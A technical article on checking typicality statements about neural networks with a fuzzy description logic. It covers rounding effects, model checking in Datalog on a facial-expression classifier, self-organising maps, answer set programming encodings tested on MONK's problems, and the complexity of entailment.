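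Any particular false state fails at every sufficiently large n, although a slightly false one may need a very large n. But a true state may still fail at some values of n, no matter how large n gets. This can happen when an exact activation lies close to a boundary between two multiples of 1/n, because its two rounded values can land on opposite sides. They then differ by only 1/n, which shrinks as n grows.

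### One statement at different values of n

Proposition 8 concerns the equations of the units and does not guarantee that rounding nearly preserves the degree of a typicality inclusion. The inclusion also depends on which inputs have the highest degree, and rounding can make many inputs tie for the highest degree where there was only one before.

In the example network, only the input (1, 0, 1) reaches the exact maximum Happy degree, 0.99995. At n = 5, Happy degrees above 0.9 round to 1, so every input with such a degree counts as typical. If the three inputs are also limited to the six values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, 103 of the 216 possible faces are typical happy faces. Four of these have a Smile degree of 0, including (0, 0, 1), whose raised cheeks alone give it a Happy degree of 0.982. T(Happy) ⊑ Smile therefore has degree 0.

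The next table repeats the calculation for finer rounding. The typical face with the weakest smile always has fully raised cheeks and no frown, so its Smile degree is the smallest multiple of 1/n that puts Happy in the top band.

| n | Typical faces have Happy above | Weakest smile among them | Degree of T(Happy) ⊑ Smile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.9995 | 0.601 | 0.601 |
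| 10,000 | 0.99995 | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| 100,000 | 0.999945 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| No rounding | Only the maximum, 0.99995 | 1 | 1 |

The degree stays at 0 for every n up to 27 because (0, 0, 1) remains in the top band for all those values. It recovers slowly because the logistic function is nearly flat at high sums. Once the cheeks are fully raised, going from no smile to a full one adds only 0.018 to Happy.

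A larger n does not always bring the degree closer to the exact one. The degree falls from 0.984 to 0.968 between n = 10,000 and n = 100,000, even though the steps are ten times smaller. At n = 10,000 the maximum happens to lie just above the bottom of its band, so few other inputs share the band. At n = 100,000 it lies near the top of a band, so more inputs below it round to the same value.

In this example the degree does approach 1 eventually, but that isn't guaranteed in general, because Gödel implication is itself discontinuous. Suppose two units depend only on Smile:

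A = φ(s − 1) and B = φ(4s − 4)

The degrees in A and B both reach their maximum of 0.5 at s = 1, so without rounding T(A) ⊑ B has degree 1. With rounding, faces that smile slightly less tie for the highest degree in A, but their degrees in B round to a lower value, and the implication equals that value. The degree of the inclusion is therefore slightly under 0.5 for every large n, and finer rounding does not bring it to 1. Proposition 8 still holds because the units' equations contain no implication.

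Giordano and Theseider Dupré found a verdict that changes with n on a trained network. They used the MONK's problems, small benchmark tasks in which a network learns a rule about robots described by features such as jacket color and body shape. On the third problem, the network had no false positives but rejected some robots that satisfied the rule. They tested whether the robots most typical of rejection all break the rule, which was false at n = 1 and true at n = 5. At n = 1, the output for every rejected robot rounds to 0, so the wrongly rejected ones count as typical too. At n = 5, only the most firmly rejected robots are typical, and they all break the rule. Each of the other statements they report at n = 1, 3, 5 and 9 had the same verdict at all four values.

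### Whether a top band is a better notion of "typical"

Using a band instead of the exact maximum makes the verdict less sensitive to tiny differences between activations and bases it on more inputs. In the face experiment by Alviano and colleagues, between 45 and 294 of the 1,194 test images were typical of each emotion at n = 5. A claim about 255 happy faces is closer to what most people would mean by "typical happy faces" than a claim about the single highest-scoring one.

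The band can also expose problems. The example network gives a high Happy output to faces with raised cheeks and still lips. These faces don't affect the unrounded statement, because they never have the highest output, but they make the statement fail at n = 5. A developer who expects happy faces to smile would want to know this. Similarly, only the coarsest rounding exposed the mistakes of the MONK's network. With n = 1, T applied to an output class selects every input whose output for that class is above 0.5, which for a yes-or-no classifier is usually every input it puts in the class.

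The difficulty is that n sets the width of the top band, the precision of the hidden units and usually the number of input values, all at once. In the face experiments, n matches the five-point scale on which people rate action units, but this gives little basis for choosing the width of the band for "typical". These choices could be separated, as Giordano and Theseider Dupré partly did by keeping the MONK's inputs at 0 and 1 while varying n for the other units.

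The bands also have fixed edges, so how far a typical input can be below the maximum depends on where the maximum falls in its band. At n = 5, if the highest exact output is 0.91, typical inputs can be at most 0.01 below it. If it is 0.89, they can be up to 0.19 below it. Counting every input within a fixed margin of the maximum, say 0.05, as typical would avoid this. With the Gödel functions, this definition would also keep all six KLM postulates at degree 1, since the proofs still work when "has the highest degree" is replaced by "is within the margin of the highest degree". The rounded semantics keeps them too, because rounded degrees still lie between 0 and 1, so the proofs apply unchanged.

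When the domain is a fixed sample, rounding mostly makes the check stricter. If a program computes the activations exactly and rounds them afterwards, the inputs with the highest exact degree also have the highest rounded degree, so they remain typical and others join them. If that rounded degree is 1, a pass at 3/5 means that the property's exact degree is above 0.5 for every typical input, including the original ones. A failure is harder to interpret, because an input that rounding added may have caused it. The exception is a class whose highest degree is at most 1/(2n). All its degrees round to 0, so it has no typical members and every statement about them passes.

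### Rounding in hidden layers

Entailment has no such safeguard, because the highest exact output may come from an input that lies between two rounded inputs. The solver also applies φₙ at every unit, so each layer's rounding errors carry into the next.

A simple bound shows how the errors can grow. Suppose every degree feeding into a logistic unit is wrong by at most e, and the absolute values of the weights add up to S. The weighted sum is then wrong by at most S·e. Since the slope of the logistic function is never more than 1/4, the activation is wrong by at most S·e/4, and rounding it adds up to 1/(2n):

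new error ≤ S·e/4 + 1/(2n)

Each unit in the second hidden layer of the happiness network receives signals from 50 units. If the weights on these connections were all 1 or −1, S would be 50. With n = 5 and an error of 0.1 in each incoming degree, the bound would be 1.35, which is wider than the whole range from 0 to 1 and so guarantees nothing. With n = 100 and incoming errors of 0.005, the bound would be about 0.07.

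Actual errors are usually smaller than the bound because some units round up and others down, but they add up when many units round in the same direction. Suppose an output unit has a bias of −2.7 and receives input from 20 hidden units, each with weight 3 and an activation of 0.09. The exact sum, including the bias, is 2.7 and the output is 0.937, which rounds to 1. At n = 5, all 20 hidden activations round to 0, the sum becomes −2.7, and the output rounds to 0. The class then loses an input that belongs among its typical members, along with any violation that input would have shown.

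Raising n reduces these errors but enlarges the search. With 17 action units as inputs, going from n = 5 to n = 10 multiplies the number of possible inputs by about 30,000, from 6¹⁷ to 11¹⁷. When the solver finds a counterexample, running the unrounded network on that input is a check that takes less computation. For (0, 0, 1), the example network gives 0.982, which confirms that a face without a smile gets a high Happy output, although not the highest. When the solver finds no counterexample, there is no input to run, and the solver may have missed one because of rounding.

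## Evidence from sampled inputs: model checking

Model checking avoids the build-up of rounding errors because it runs the trained network itself, at full precision, on a set of sample inputs. To check T(C) ⊑ D ≥ α with the Gödel functions, the procedure of Alviano and colleagues has four steps:

1. Run the network on each sample input and record the activations of the units named in C and D.
2. Combine these activations into each input's degree in C, and keep the inputs with the highest degree, provided it is above 0.
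3. Compute the degree in D of each input kept.
4. Pass the statement if each input's degree in D is at least α or at least its degree in C. Any input that meets neither condition is a counterexample.

The statement T(Happy ⊓ Frown) ⊑ Cheek ≥ 0.1 fails on the four sample faces. The face x2 has the highest degree in Happy ⊓ Frown, 0.2. Its Cheek degree is 0, which is below both 0.1 and 0.2, so x2 is the counterexample.

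A strict inclusion needs no search for typical inputs, so every input goes to the last two steps. If T appears on the right, the program must also find the typical members of that concept. Alviano and colleagues prove that all these checks take polynomial time in the sizes of the formula and the interpretation. The interpretation's size is the number of named units times the number of inputs. Checking T(happiness) ⊑ au12 on their 1,194 test images requires only 2,388 activations, although the network has about 2.9 million weights. The weights are used only to run the network, and running it on all the images takes about 3.5 billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

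Model checking takes time polynomial in the size of the sample, but a sample covering every combination of 17 action units at six levels each would contain about 17 trillion inputs.

The procedure uses only activations, so someone who can run the network but cannot see its weights can check statements about its inputs and outputs. Statements about hidden units require access to those units' activations. For example, Geoffrey Hinton's family-tree network learned to answer questions about relatives and has hidden units that respond to age. Giordano and colleagues suggest checking whether, when the first person is old and the relationship is "husband", the second person is normally old too.

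### The Datalog program

Bartoli, Botta and colleagues (2022), in *Model Checking Verification of MultiLayer Perceptrons in Datalog*, wrote the procedure as a set of rules in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from a database. A preprocessing step runs the network, rounds the activation of each named unit to the nearest multiple of 1/n and writes one fact per input. For the four faces, with n = 5 and the units Happy and Smile, the facts would be:

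| Fact | Happy | Smile |
|---|---|---|
| individual(1, 5, 5) | 0.995, rounded to 5/5 | 1, or 5/5 |
| individual(2, 4, 4) | 0.881, rounded to 4/5 | 0.8, or 4/5 |
| individual(3, 4, 3) | 0.832, rounded to 4/5 | 0.6, or 3/5 |
| individual(4, 0, 1) | 0.018, rounded to 0 | 0.2, or 1/5 |

The rules then compute degrees for compound concepts. The rule for "and", for example, takes the smaller of two values. Another group of rules finds the highest value of C among the inputs and marks the inputs with that value as typical. The last rules list every input where the formula's value is below the threshold. A developer can then look up the images for those inputs.

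The rule for the highest value contains a "not", and negation can give a logic program several models or none. Bartoli and colleagues use a restricted form, called weakly stratified negation, in which the solver can determine the facts under a "not" before applying the rule. The program therefore has exactly one model, which is the rounded interpretation of the network. The model's size grows linearly with the number of inputs, the number of named units and n. A short script in an ordinary programming language would give the same results, but the Datalog rules for the connectives follow those in the group's entailment programs, so model checking and entailment evaluate a formula in the same way.

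The program rounds only once for each named unit, after the network has finished its calculation. For example, the network uses a face's AU12 value of 0.31 as it is, and the program then records it as 0.4 and rounds the output. Taking a minimum or maximum adds no further error, because rounding two degrees before taking the smaller or larger one gives the same result as rounding afterwards.

Implication is different because a small change from rounding can greatly change its value. Without rounding, a face with a Happy degree of 0.21 and a Smile degree of 0.20 gives Happy ⊑ Smile a value of 0.20. At n = 5, both degrees round to 0.2 and the value becomes 1. Rounding thus removes some of the sharp drops that make strict inclusions fragile under the Gödel functions.

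The 2022 program used the older, crisp T, and Alviano and colleagues adapted the program to the graded T. The two versions of T agree whenever the highest degree in a class rounds to 1, as it does for happiness, and both papers report the same counterexample counts for T(happiness) ⊑ au12 ≥ 3/5 and ≥ 4/5.

### Four emotions

Bartoli and colleagues' main test of the method uses RAF-DB, a collection of almost 30,000 face images that people have labelled with one basic emotion or a combination of two. The group selected the 4,283 images with a single label of surprise, fear, happiness or anger. The classes were very uneven in size, so the group dropped some images from the larger ones and added altered copies, such as rotated or flipped versions, to the smaller ones, which brought the total to 5,975.

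A program called OpenFace 2.0 estimates the strength of 17 action units in each image, and the network receives only these 17 numbers. The researchers rescaled them to match the distribution they would expect from human coders. The network has 3,600 hidden ReLU units and a softmax output, and its F1 score is 0.744. This score combines the share of a class's images that are classified correctly with the share of the network's answers for that class that are correct, and a perfect classifier scores 1. Alviano and colleagues attribute the modest score to the quality of the data.

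For the statements to check, the researchers drew on a table of emotions and action units that the psychologists Waller and colleagues published in 2008. The sample was the test set of 1,194 images, and n was 5. The table gives the number of counterexamples to T(E) ⊑ F ≥ k/5:

| E | F | Typical cases | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| happiness | au12 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 35 |
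| happiness | au6 ⊔ au12 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 32 |
| happiness | au6 ⊓ au12 | 255 | 6 | 15 | 23 | 98 |
| happiness | au1 ⊔ au6 ⊔ au12 ⊔ au14 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| surprise | au1 ⊔ au2 ⊔ au5 | 294 | 54 | 66 | 79 | 140 |
| surprise | au1 ⊔ au5 ⊔ au15 ⊔ au20 ⊔ au26 | 294 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 59 |
| fear | au1 ⊔ au2 ⊔ au4 ⊔ au5 | 45 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 21 |
| fear | au1 ⊔ au2 ⊔ au4 ⊔ au5 ⊔ au20 ⊔ au26 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
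| anger | au4 ⊔ au5 ⊔ au7 ⊔ au23 | 212 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 44 |

T(happiness) ⊑ au12 fails at 3/5 because of a single face, whose AU12 value rounds to 2/5. All 255 typical happy faces therefore show at least a moderate smile by OpenFace's measure. The strict version fails even at 1/5.

The network gives its top happiness scores only to faces that smile (AU12), but many of these faces do not have strongly raised cheeks (AU6). A face fails au6 ⊓ au12 if it falls short on either action unit, and fails au6 ⊔ au12 only if it falls short on both. At k = 4, the number of faces that fall short on AU6 is therefore 98 + 32 − 35 = 95, compared with 35 for AU12. Of the 35 faces without a strong smile, only three have strongly raised cheeks. At k = 1, six typical happy faces have no measurable cheek raising, but every one of them smiles.

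For surprise, the simpler statement described the network poorly, because 54 of the 294 typical surprised faces show none of AU1 and AU2 (raised brows) or AU5 (raised upper eyelids). The second statement drops AU2 and adds AU15 (lowered lip corners), AU20 (stretched lips) and AU26 (dropped jaw). Only two faces fail it at k = 1. Since the 54 faces lack AU1 and AU5, at least 52 of them must show at least one of the three mouth and jaw movements. The counts don't show which, though the dropped jaw seems the most likely. A developer who expected raised brows in every confident "surprise" would learn that the network often gives that classification without them.

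Fear follows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Seven of the 45 typical fearful faces show none of the four brow and eyelid movements, and all seven show AU20 or AU26.

At n = 5, a top degree of 1 means an output above 0.9. The softmax outputs add up to 1, so if the highest output for each emotion is above 0.9, as it is for happiness, no image can be typical of two emotions. The four groups of typical cases would then contain 806 different images, about two thirds of the test set. Whether an image is typical depends only on the network's output, so a face that people labelled angry is among the 255 typical happy faces if the network gives it a happiness output above 0.9.

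### Averages alongside worst cases

A count of counterexamples does not tell us how far the typical cases have a property on average. Bartoli and colleagues therefore also compute conditional probabilities of fuzzy events, following a definition that Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory, gave in 1968. If input x has probability p(x), the probability of a concept C is its expected degree:

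P(C) = the sum of C(x)·p(x) over all inputs x

For the conditional probability they follow Philippe Smets:

P(D | C) = P(C ⊓ D) / P(C)

Every input in the sample has the same probability, so P(D | C) is the total degree of C ⊓ D divided by the total degree of C. On the four faces, the degrees of Happy ⊓ Smile add up to 2.413 and those of Happy to 2.725, so P(Smile | Happy) is 0.885, compared with a degree of 0.6 for the strict inclusion.

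If the condition is T(C) and every typical input has degree 1, the formula reduces to the average degree of D over the typical inputs. Bartoli and colleagues report that P(au12 | T(happiness)) is above 4/5, despite the 35 counterexamples at that threshold. This is consistent with the counts, since one face has an AU12 value of 2/5, 34 have 3/5 and the other 220 have 4/5 or 1, which puts the average between 0.77 and 0.94.

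The two measures differ much more for T(happiness) ⊑ au6 ⊓ au12, which has degree 0 because six faces have no raised cheeks, while the same calculation gives a P(au6 ⊓ au12 | T(happiness)) between 0.69 and 0.81. The average is more informative for describing the network's usual behavior, but it could hide the failures that matter for a safety requirement.

With the Gödel functions, these numbers don't always behave like probabilities when the condition is graded. On the four faces, P(Smile | Happy) is 0.885 and P(¬Smile | Happy) is 0.227, which add up to 1.11. This happens because, for x2 and x3, the minimum of Smile and Happy plus the minimum of ¬Smile and Happy is more than the degree of Happy. The product functions would avoid this, since a·b and a·(1 − b) add up to a. Conditioning on typical cases of degree 1 also avoids it, so the figure for au12 is unaffected.

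Under this definition, the probability of a concept given a single input is the input's degree of membership in that concept. Bartoli and colleagues describe this degree as a subjective probability, or degree of belief, that the input belongs to the class. It need not match any frequency. For example, a network may output 0.95 for every image in a group when people labelled only 80% of those images happy.

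### Self-organising maps

Giordano and colleagues first used model checking on self-organising maps, using distance in place of activation. They count a stimulus as a member of a category C if it is no farther from C's best-matching units than the farthest known member is. Members closer to those units are more typical. The domain includes the units' weight vectors as well as the stimuli, and a best-matching unit has distance 0 from its category. The typical members of C are therefore its best-matching units and any stimulus that coincides with one of them.

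A check between two learned categories therefore does not depend on the sample. To decide whether typical elephants are big animals, a program only has to measure the distance from each of Elephant's best-matching units to the nearest one of Big. The statement is true if none of these distances is greater than the distance for Big's farthest known member. New stimuli change the result only if the map trains on them. In a multilayer perceptron, by contrast, a new face can replace the typical happy face.

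For a strict inclusion, Giordano and colleagues use a similar shortcut. They add the distance of Elephant's farthest known member from its category to the largest distance between Elephant's units and Big, and require the sum to be no greater than the distance of Big's farthest known member. If this condition is met, every elephant is big, but the converse fails. Suppose animals differ only in size:

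| | Best-matching units | Distance of farthest known member |
|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 6 | 0.8 |
| Big | 4 and 8 | 2.5 |

The unit at 6 is 2 away from the nearest unit of Big, so typical elephants are big. The shortcut condition for the strict inclusion fails, because 2 + 0.8 = 2.8 exceeds 2.5. The strict inclusion still holds, because elephants range in size from 5.2 to 6.8 and big animals from 1.5 to 10.5. The condition is therefore sufficient for a strict inclusion but not necessary.

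Both shortcuts take a number of steps proportional to b², where b is the largest number of best-matching units in a category. Compound concepts such as "elephant or zebra" take more steps, because the program has to combine the categories' separate orderings and compare pairs of stimuli. Giordano and colleagues bound the number of steps by n³·k, where n here is the number of stimuli and k the number of categories. With 1,194 stimuli and four categories, that would be about 7 billion steps. Their combined ordering also gives priority to the more specific category. If the map places penguins among the birds, the typical members of Penguin ⊓ Bird are typical penguins, even though these are unusual birds.

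In the fuzzy reading, a stimulus belongs to a category to degree e^(−r), where the relative distance r is its distance from the category divided by that of the farthest known member. The degree is 1 at a best-matching unit and about 0.37 for the farthest known member, so thresholds mean something different on a map than on a perceptron. The unit at size 6 belongs to Elephant to degree 1, but to Big only to degree e^(−0.8), or 0.45. With the Gödel functions, the fuzzy inclusion Elephant ⊑ Big therefore cannot pass a threshold of 0.5, even though the two-valued statement "typical elephants are big" is true. Giordano and colleagues suggest using such values to measure how plausible a typicality inclusion is and to build a weighted knowledge base.

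The probabilistic reading applies Zadeh's definition to these degrees, so e^(−r) becomes the probability of the category given the stimulus. Giordano and colleagues developed this for maps before using the same approach for perceptrons.

The article on maps contains definitions and bounds on computation but no verification experiment. The evidence for the distance measure comes from psychology, where Gliozzi and Plunkett showed that it reproduces two known effects in how people generalise from examples. One is that people extend a category further if its known members vary more. The formula divides an item's distance from the category by the distance of the category's farthest member. This divisor is larger for a varied category, so the same distance gives a smaller ratio.

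### What a pass on a sample supports

A pass establishes the statement for the sample, and with a typicality statement even the removal of an input can change the verdict. The table gives the unrounded degrees as the example sample shrinks:

| Sample | T(Happy) ⊑ Smile | Happy ⊑ Smile |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3, x4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| x2, x3, x4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| x3, x4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| x4 | 1 | 1 |

Without x1, the typical happy face is x2, whose Smile degree of 0.8 is below its Happy degree of 0.881. Removing inputs can only raise the degree of the strict inclusion or leave it unchanged, because fewer inputs remain that could give a low value. The degree of the typicality inclusion falls twice and then rises.

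With rounding, the verdicts are more stable once the sample contains an input whose degree rounds to 1. No input can have a higher rounded degree, so new inputs can join the typical ones but not displace them, and a counterexample remains one however many images we add. In the face experiment, T(happiness) is in effect the fixed class of faces with a happiness output above 0.9, and the test images provide a sample of it.

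This makes it possible to estimate how common counterexamples are outside the sample. T(happiness) ⊑ au12 ≥ 2/5 had no counterexamples among 255 faces. If a fraction q of all such faces were counterexamples, the chance of seeing none in 255 independent draws would be (1 − q)²⁵⁵. This falls to 5% when q is about 1.2%, which is therefore the 95% upper bound on the counterexample rate. Fear at 2/5, with AU20 and AU26 included, also had no counterexamples, but there were only 45 faces, so the bound is 6.4%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 typical cases with no counterexamples.

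The calculation assumes independent draws, which is doubtful here. The 1,194 test images are almost exactly a fifth of the 5,975 processed images, so the researchers probably split the data after adding the altered copies. Two versions of one photograph may then both be in the test set, or be split between the test and training sets. If the 255 typical happy faces came from only 128 photographs, the bound would rise to about 2.3%. The effect varies by emotion because the researchers copied images only in the smaller classes. Bartoli and colleagues do not list how many copies each class received. Copies shared with the training set could also raise the F1 score above what it would be on new photographs.

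Even with independent draws, the bound would apply only to images from the same source, prepared in the same way. Dropping images from some classes and copying those in others changed the mix of emotions, so the faces with a happiness output above 0.9 may be a different mix in ordinary use. The statement also depends on OpenFace's estimate of AU12, so a face that isn't smiling can satisfy the statement if OpenFace makes errors on beards or in poor lighting.

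Passing the check also does not show that the network uses the feature. Suppose the example network had a fourth input, Teeth, with weight 0, and each of the four faces showed its teeth exactly as much as it smiled. T(Happy) ⊑ Teeth would have degree 1 on the sample, although teeth have no effect on the output. Similarly, the faces with high happiness outputs might all smile because people who raise their cheeks usually smile too. One could test this by taking the 255 typical happy faces, setting AU12 to 0 while leaving the other inputs unchanged, and adding the altered inputs to the sample. Any altered input that still had an output above 0.9 would be a counterexample not found among the ordinary photographs.

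*From Common Sense Reasoning to Neural Network Models* (Bartoli, Botta and colleagues, 2022) reports that the group found such missing cases in a smaller happiness network with 17 yes-or-no inputs. Of the 131,072 possible inputs, 1,446 were typical happy faces, and four of these did not fully satisfy au6 ⊔ au12. None of the four occurred in the data, so no sample of the available images could have revealed them.

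## Evidence from all inputs: logical entailment

Checking entailment can reveal counterexamples that appear in no available photograph, because it covers every possible input. For the 17 action units at n = 5, a canonical model would contain 17 trillion inputs, so the group's programs do not build one. To decide whether the knowledge base entails T(C) ⊑ D ≥ α, they search for a single input that has the highest possible degree in C and violates the statement. If none exists, the knowledge base entails the statement.

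### The search as a logic program

Giordano and Theseider Dupré wrote this search in answer set programming (ASP). Their program describes one individual, which stands for a typical C. Each answer set (a set of facts that satisfies the program's rules) assigns this individual a degree in every unit, and these degrees must satisfy the network's rounded equations. In a feedforward network, the input degrees determine all the others, so the program has one answer set for each combination of input degrees.

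The following program checks T(Happy) ⊑ Smile ≥ 3/5 on the example network at n = 5. It simplifies the group's encodings and represents each degree as a whole number from 0 to 5.

```
val(0..5).
unit(smile). unit(frown). unit(cheek). unit(happy).

% give each unit exactly one degree
1 { eval(U,V) : val(V) } 1 :- unit(U).

% the weighted sum for Happy, multiplied by 5
sum(6*S - 4*F + 6*C - 10) :-
    eval(smile,S), eval(frown,F), eval(cheek,C).

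% rule out degrees that break the network's equation
:- sum(W), phi(W,V), not eval(happy,V).

% first priority: the highest degree in Happy
:~ eval(happy,V). [-V@2]

% second priority: a face that violates the statement
counterexample :- eval(happy,H), eval(smile,S), S < H, S < 3.
:~ counterexample. [-1@1]
```

A line that starts with `:-` is a ban, and a line that starts with `:~` is a preference, with its priority after the @ sign. The facts for phi, which the fragment leaves out, list the rounded activation for each sum:

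| Sum | −11 or less | −10 to −5 | −4 to 0 | 1 to 4 | 5 to 10 | 11 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Four units with six possible degrees each give 1,296 combinations, and the ban leaves 216, one for each face. The first preference keeps the 103 faces with a Happy degree of 5/5. Of these, 26 have a Smile degree below 3/5, and the second preference makes the solver return one of them. The knowledge base therefore does not entail the statement at n = 5.

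T(Happy) ⊑ Smile ⊔ Cheek ≥ 2/5 passes. A counterexample would need degrees of at most 1/5 in both Smile and Cheek, so its weighted sum would be at most −2 + 1.2 + 1.2 = 0.4. That is too low, because a face needs a sum of about 2.2 for its Happy degree to round to 1. The solver would still return a face with the highest Happy degree, but without the fact "counterexample".

Trained weights are real numbers, but the ASP program uses integers, so Giordano and Theseider Dupré round each weight to a fixed number of decimal places and multiply it by a power of ten. This adds a small error to the one from rounding activations. With three decimal places, each weight is off by at most 0.0005, so a sum of seven terms is off by at most 0.0035.

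Instead of the two preference lines above, the 2022 program used asprin, a system in which programmers define their own preferences between answer sets, to select the answer sets with the highest degree in C. The statement passes if all the selected answer sets satisfy it. The same two researchers had earlier used asprin for two-valued concepts in *Weighted Conditional EL^⊥ Knowledge Bases with Integer Weights* (2021), which they described as a first step towards many-valued approximations.

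Giordano and Theseider Dupré also proved that the method is sound and complete for the rounded semantics, meaning that a canonical model violates the statement exactly when one of the preferred answer sets does. The proof in their appendix turns an answer set into a model containing an element with the same degrees, and turns any element of a model into an answer set. A canonical model contains a counterpart of every such element, so the highest degree among the answer sets is also the highest degree in the canonical model.

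One individual is enough because the logic has no roles. With roles, the degree to which an input belongs to a concept could depend on other inputs, and the program would have to describe those inputs too.

### The first trained networks

Giordano and Theseider Dupré tested the program on two small networks trained for the MONK's problems about robots. Each robot has six features with two to four possible values, such as a round, square or octagonal head. Each network has 17 yes-or-no inputs, one for each value. Since a robot has exactly one value for each feature, only 432 robots are possible.

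A robot satisfies the rule for problem 1 if its jacket is red or its head and body have the same shape. The network for problem 1 has three hidden units and one output, and the network for problem 3 has two hidden units. If each layer connects fully to the next, the first network has 54 connections and the second has 36.

The table gives the main statements about the first network, where o is the output unit and h1, h2 and h3 are the hidden units. The verdicts were the same at n = 1, 3, 5 and 9. The third column gives the number of possible robots that have the property, calculated from the features.

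| Typical cases of | Property | Robots with the property | Entailed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o | Red jacket, or head and body of the same shape | 216 | Yes |
| o | Red jacket, or head and body both round or both square | 180 | No |
| o | Head and body of the same shape | 144 | No |
| h1 | Red jacket, or neither head nor body round | 252 | Yes |
| h2 | Red jacket, or neither head nor body octagonal | 252 | Yes |
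| h3 | Jacket not red, or head or body square | 384 | Yes |

The first statement, that typical accepted robots satisfy the rule, took less than 10 seconds to check at each value of n. Typical accepted robots satisfy the full rule but not always the version without matching octagons, so some of them must have an octagonal head and body and a non-red jacket. The other failure means that some must have a red jacket and a head and body of different shapes. The network therefore gives its highest outputs to robots of both kinds, as it should.

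The statements about hidden units describe what activates each one, but some exclude few inputs. The property for h3, for example, excludes only the 48 robots, out of 432, that have a red jacket and no square part. The method also tests only proposed properties, so people still have to suggest what a hidden unit might mean.

For problem 3, whose training data contained some wrong labels, the solver confirmed at all four values of n that typical accepted robots satisfy the rule. Only the result for typical rejected robots changed with n.

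Giordano and Theseider Dupré attribute the result for problem 1 at n = 1 to the network's perfect accuracy, because all accepted robots then count as typical. But the hidden units also round to 0 or 1 in this version, so the original network's perfect accuracy does not guarantee the result, and the solver had to check the rounded network separately.

These experiments show that the encoding works on trained networks, but the task did not require it, because a short program could run either network on all 432 robots almost instantly. A solver becomes useful only when there are too many inputs to try one by one.

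### How hard the problem is

In *Complexity and scalability of defeasible reasoning in many-valued weighted knowledge bases*, Alviano and colleagues proved that the rounded entailment problem is complete for the complexity class P^NP[log]. This means that the problem belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

The class is defined in terms of NP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. For example, "does any face have a Happy degree of 1?" is in NP because such a face is the proof, and one run of the rounded network confirms its degree. Finding the face may take much longer. No known algorithm solves every NP problem in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe none exists.

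An NP oracle is an imaginary device that answers any NP question in one step. P^NP[log] contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time using such an oracle, with the number of queries growing at most logarithmically with the problem's size. In practice, a solver replaces the oracle, and each answer may take anywhere from a fraction of a second to an impractically long time.

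To show that entailment belongs to the class, Alviano and colleagues ask two questions for each degree v/n above 0:

- Is there an input with this degree in C?
- Is there an input with this degree in C that violates the statement?

The algorithm can run all 2n queries at once. It then finds the highest degree for which the first answer is yes, and the second answer for that degree determines whether the property is entailed. The table shows the ten answers for T(Happy) ⊑ Smile ⊔ Cheek ≥ 2/5 on the example network at n = 5.

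| Degree in Happy | 1/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 4/5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does any face have it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does such a face violate the statement? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The highest degree of any face is 1, and no face with that degree violates the statement, so the knowledge base entails it. The yes answers at lower degrees show that the strict inclusion Happy ⊑ Smile ⊔ Cheek ≥ 2/5 fails, but they don't affect the typical version.

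The logarithmic bound then follows from Buss and Hay's 1991 theorem that asking polynomially many questions at once is no more powerful than asking logarithmically many one after another. In this case, a binary search shows why. When n = 5, the first question can be whether any input has a degree of at least 3/5, and the answer narrows the range for the next question. Three questions find the highest degree and a fourth checks for a counterexample, however large the network is. When n = 1,000, eleven questions in total are enough.

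Verifying a strict inclusion requires one check for any input that violates it. Adding T requires only a few more checks of the same type. Each check is difficult, however, because the number of inputs grows exponentially with the number of input units.

The result tightened a 2022 bound by Giordano and Theseider Dupré, who showed that the problem belongs to Π₂ᵖ, a class of problems of the form "for every x there is a y". Typicality statements have this form because T(C) ⊑ D ≥ α is true if, for every input that violates the strict version, there is another input with a higher degree in C. Separate searches for each violating input are unnecessary, since whether an input with a higher degree exists depends only on the violating input's degree in C, and there are only n + 1 possible degrees. Alviano and colleagues noted that the two classes are unlikely to be equal and took this as a sign that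 a better encoding was possible.

### Why no shortcut is likely

Alviano and colleagues proved that entailment is at least as hard as every other problem in P^NP[log] by translating a problem already known to be complete for the class into a question about a weighted knowledge base. Given a list of clauses, each a set of alternatives such as "p or not q", the complete problem is to decide whether the largest number of clauses that can be true together is even.

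Suppose there are n clauses. The knowledge base uses the n + 1 degrees 0, 1/n, 2/n, ..., 1 and the activation function min(max(u/n, 0), 1), which is a straight line cut off at 0 and 1. Its units do the following:

1. One unit for each variable has degree 0 or 1, for false or true.
2. One unit for each clause has degree 1 if at least one of its alternatives is true, and 0 otherwise.
3. A unit called Sat has degree k/n, where k is the number of true clauses.
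4. A chain of units starts at 1 and switches between 1 and 0 at each true clause. Its last unit, Even, therefore has degree 1 exactly when k is even.

The typical cases of Sat are the assignments of true and false that satisfy the most clauses. Checking T(Sat) ⊑ Even ≥ 1 therefore means checking whether the largest possible number of true clauses is even.

For the three clauses "p", "not p" and "q", the units have these degrees:

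| p | q | True clauses | Sat | Even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| True | False | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| False | True | 2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| False | False | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |

The first and third assignments are typical of Sat, and Even has degree 1 in both, so the knowledge base entails the statement. An algorithm that decided every such entailment quickly would also solve every problem in the class quickly, including every problem in NP.

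The knowledge base in the proof has no strict inclusions and no statements about individuals, and the query compares two single units, so the general problem remains hard even when the method is restricted to simple statements about plain networks. In the proof, each variable's unit feeds back into itself with weight n², which forces its degree to 0 or 1. A separate input unit connected with the same weight would have the same effect, so the hardness result also applies to feedforward networks with this activation function.

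We cannot predict from these worst-case results how long a particular trained network will take to verify. Solvers often handle large NP problems that arise in practice, so only experiments can show which networks they can verify in a reasonable time.

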